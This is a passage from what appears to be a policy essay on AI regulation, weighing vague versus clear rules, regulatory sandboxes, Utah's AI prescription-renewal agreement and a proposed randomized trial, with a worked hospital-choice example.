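| Everyone adopts and can't stop | −10 | −10 |

Waiting is best if harms become apparent without anyone using the technology, but if they appear only through use, waiting never reveals whether it is safe. A reversible trial with 5% of users is slightly worse than waiting in the first case and much better in the second. This assumes that 5% of users are enough to reveal the harm, which may be false for rare or slow harms.

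Neither model is a good argument for vague rules. A vague rule slows firms that fear inspection more than it slows firms that don't, so careful firms may wait while careless ones adopt. A regulator that wants slow adoption can limit the number of users directly.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue instead that regulators need some legal uncertainty in order to learn. If a law requires "human oversight" without defining it, companies, auditors and authorities have to work out what it means for real systems, and regulators can use the results to write better standards. A detailed standard written too early would soon be out of date and need more standards to patch it. The team's long-term aim is still legal certainty.

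This conceptual argument has no data behind it and assumes that firms show regulators how they interpret the law. Most employers in New York did not do this. The hiring law's vague scope led them to get private legal opinions and stay silent, so the city could learn very little. A sandbox avoids this problem because participants have to report, and in the EU the authority and the firm write a joint report at the end.

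Clear rules can also be revised. Utah's agreement lists the drugs and the checks in writing, so Doctronic knows the current rules, but the office can amend the safety protocol as the state learns more. When rules change, firms lose money they spent on the old version, and those that expect frequent changes will hesitate to invest. A fixed review date would limit these problems. Regulators could also specify early what firms must measure and set the pass marks later, which is close to the "common core" that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues recommend.

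### Faster adoption or safer systems?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic programs. One would be worth 100 to it under clear rules. The other makes half as many errors but costs more, so it would be worth 90. Unclear rules lower the value of each by 30, and the hospital won't deploy anything worth less than 80.

| Whose rules become clear | Cheaper program | Program with fewer errors | Hospital's choice |
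|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 70 | 60 | Neither |
| Both programs' | 100 | 90 | Cheaper program |
| Only programs with good results in real use | 70 | 90 | Program with fewer errors |

Clearer rules for everyone lead to faster adoption, but they give the hospital no new reason to pay for accuracy. Postponement, a single national law, and guidance that only explains who is covered all have this effect. Patients may still benefit if the cheaper program is better than none. Upstart's no-action letter came with testing and reports, but the company could give it up when the conditions became inconvenient.

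Instruments that reward evidence of good results could steer firms towards safer systems. Regulators could base a standard on error rates, offer a safe harbour only to firms that repair faults, or require outsiders to measure the effects on patients or borrowers before a firm can leave a trial. Grennan and Town's work on stents supports the idea that required testing helps hospitals choose, but nobody appears to have tested such an instrument for AI.

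Utah is well placed to run a randomized trial of AI prescription renewals. It could send a random half of the patients who ask for an AI renewal to a physician instead, then compare how many in each group stop taking their medicine or end up in hospital. Because both groups would have asked for the AI, differences between patients who choose it and those who don't wouldn't skew the comparison.
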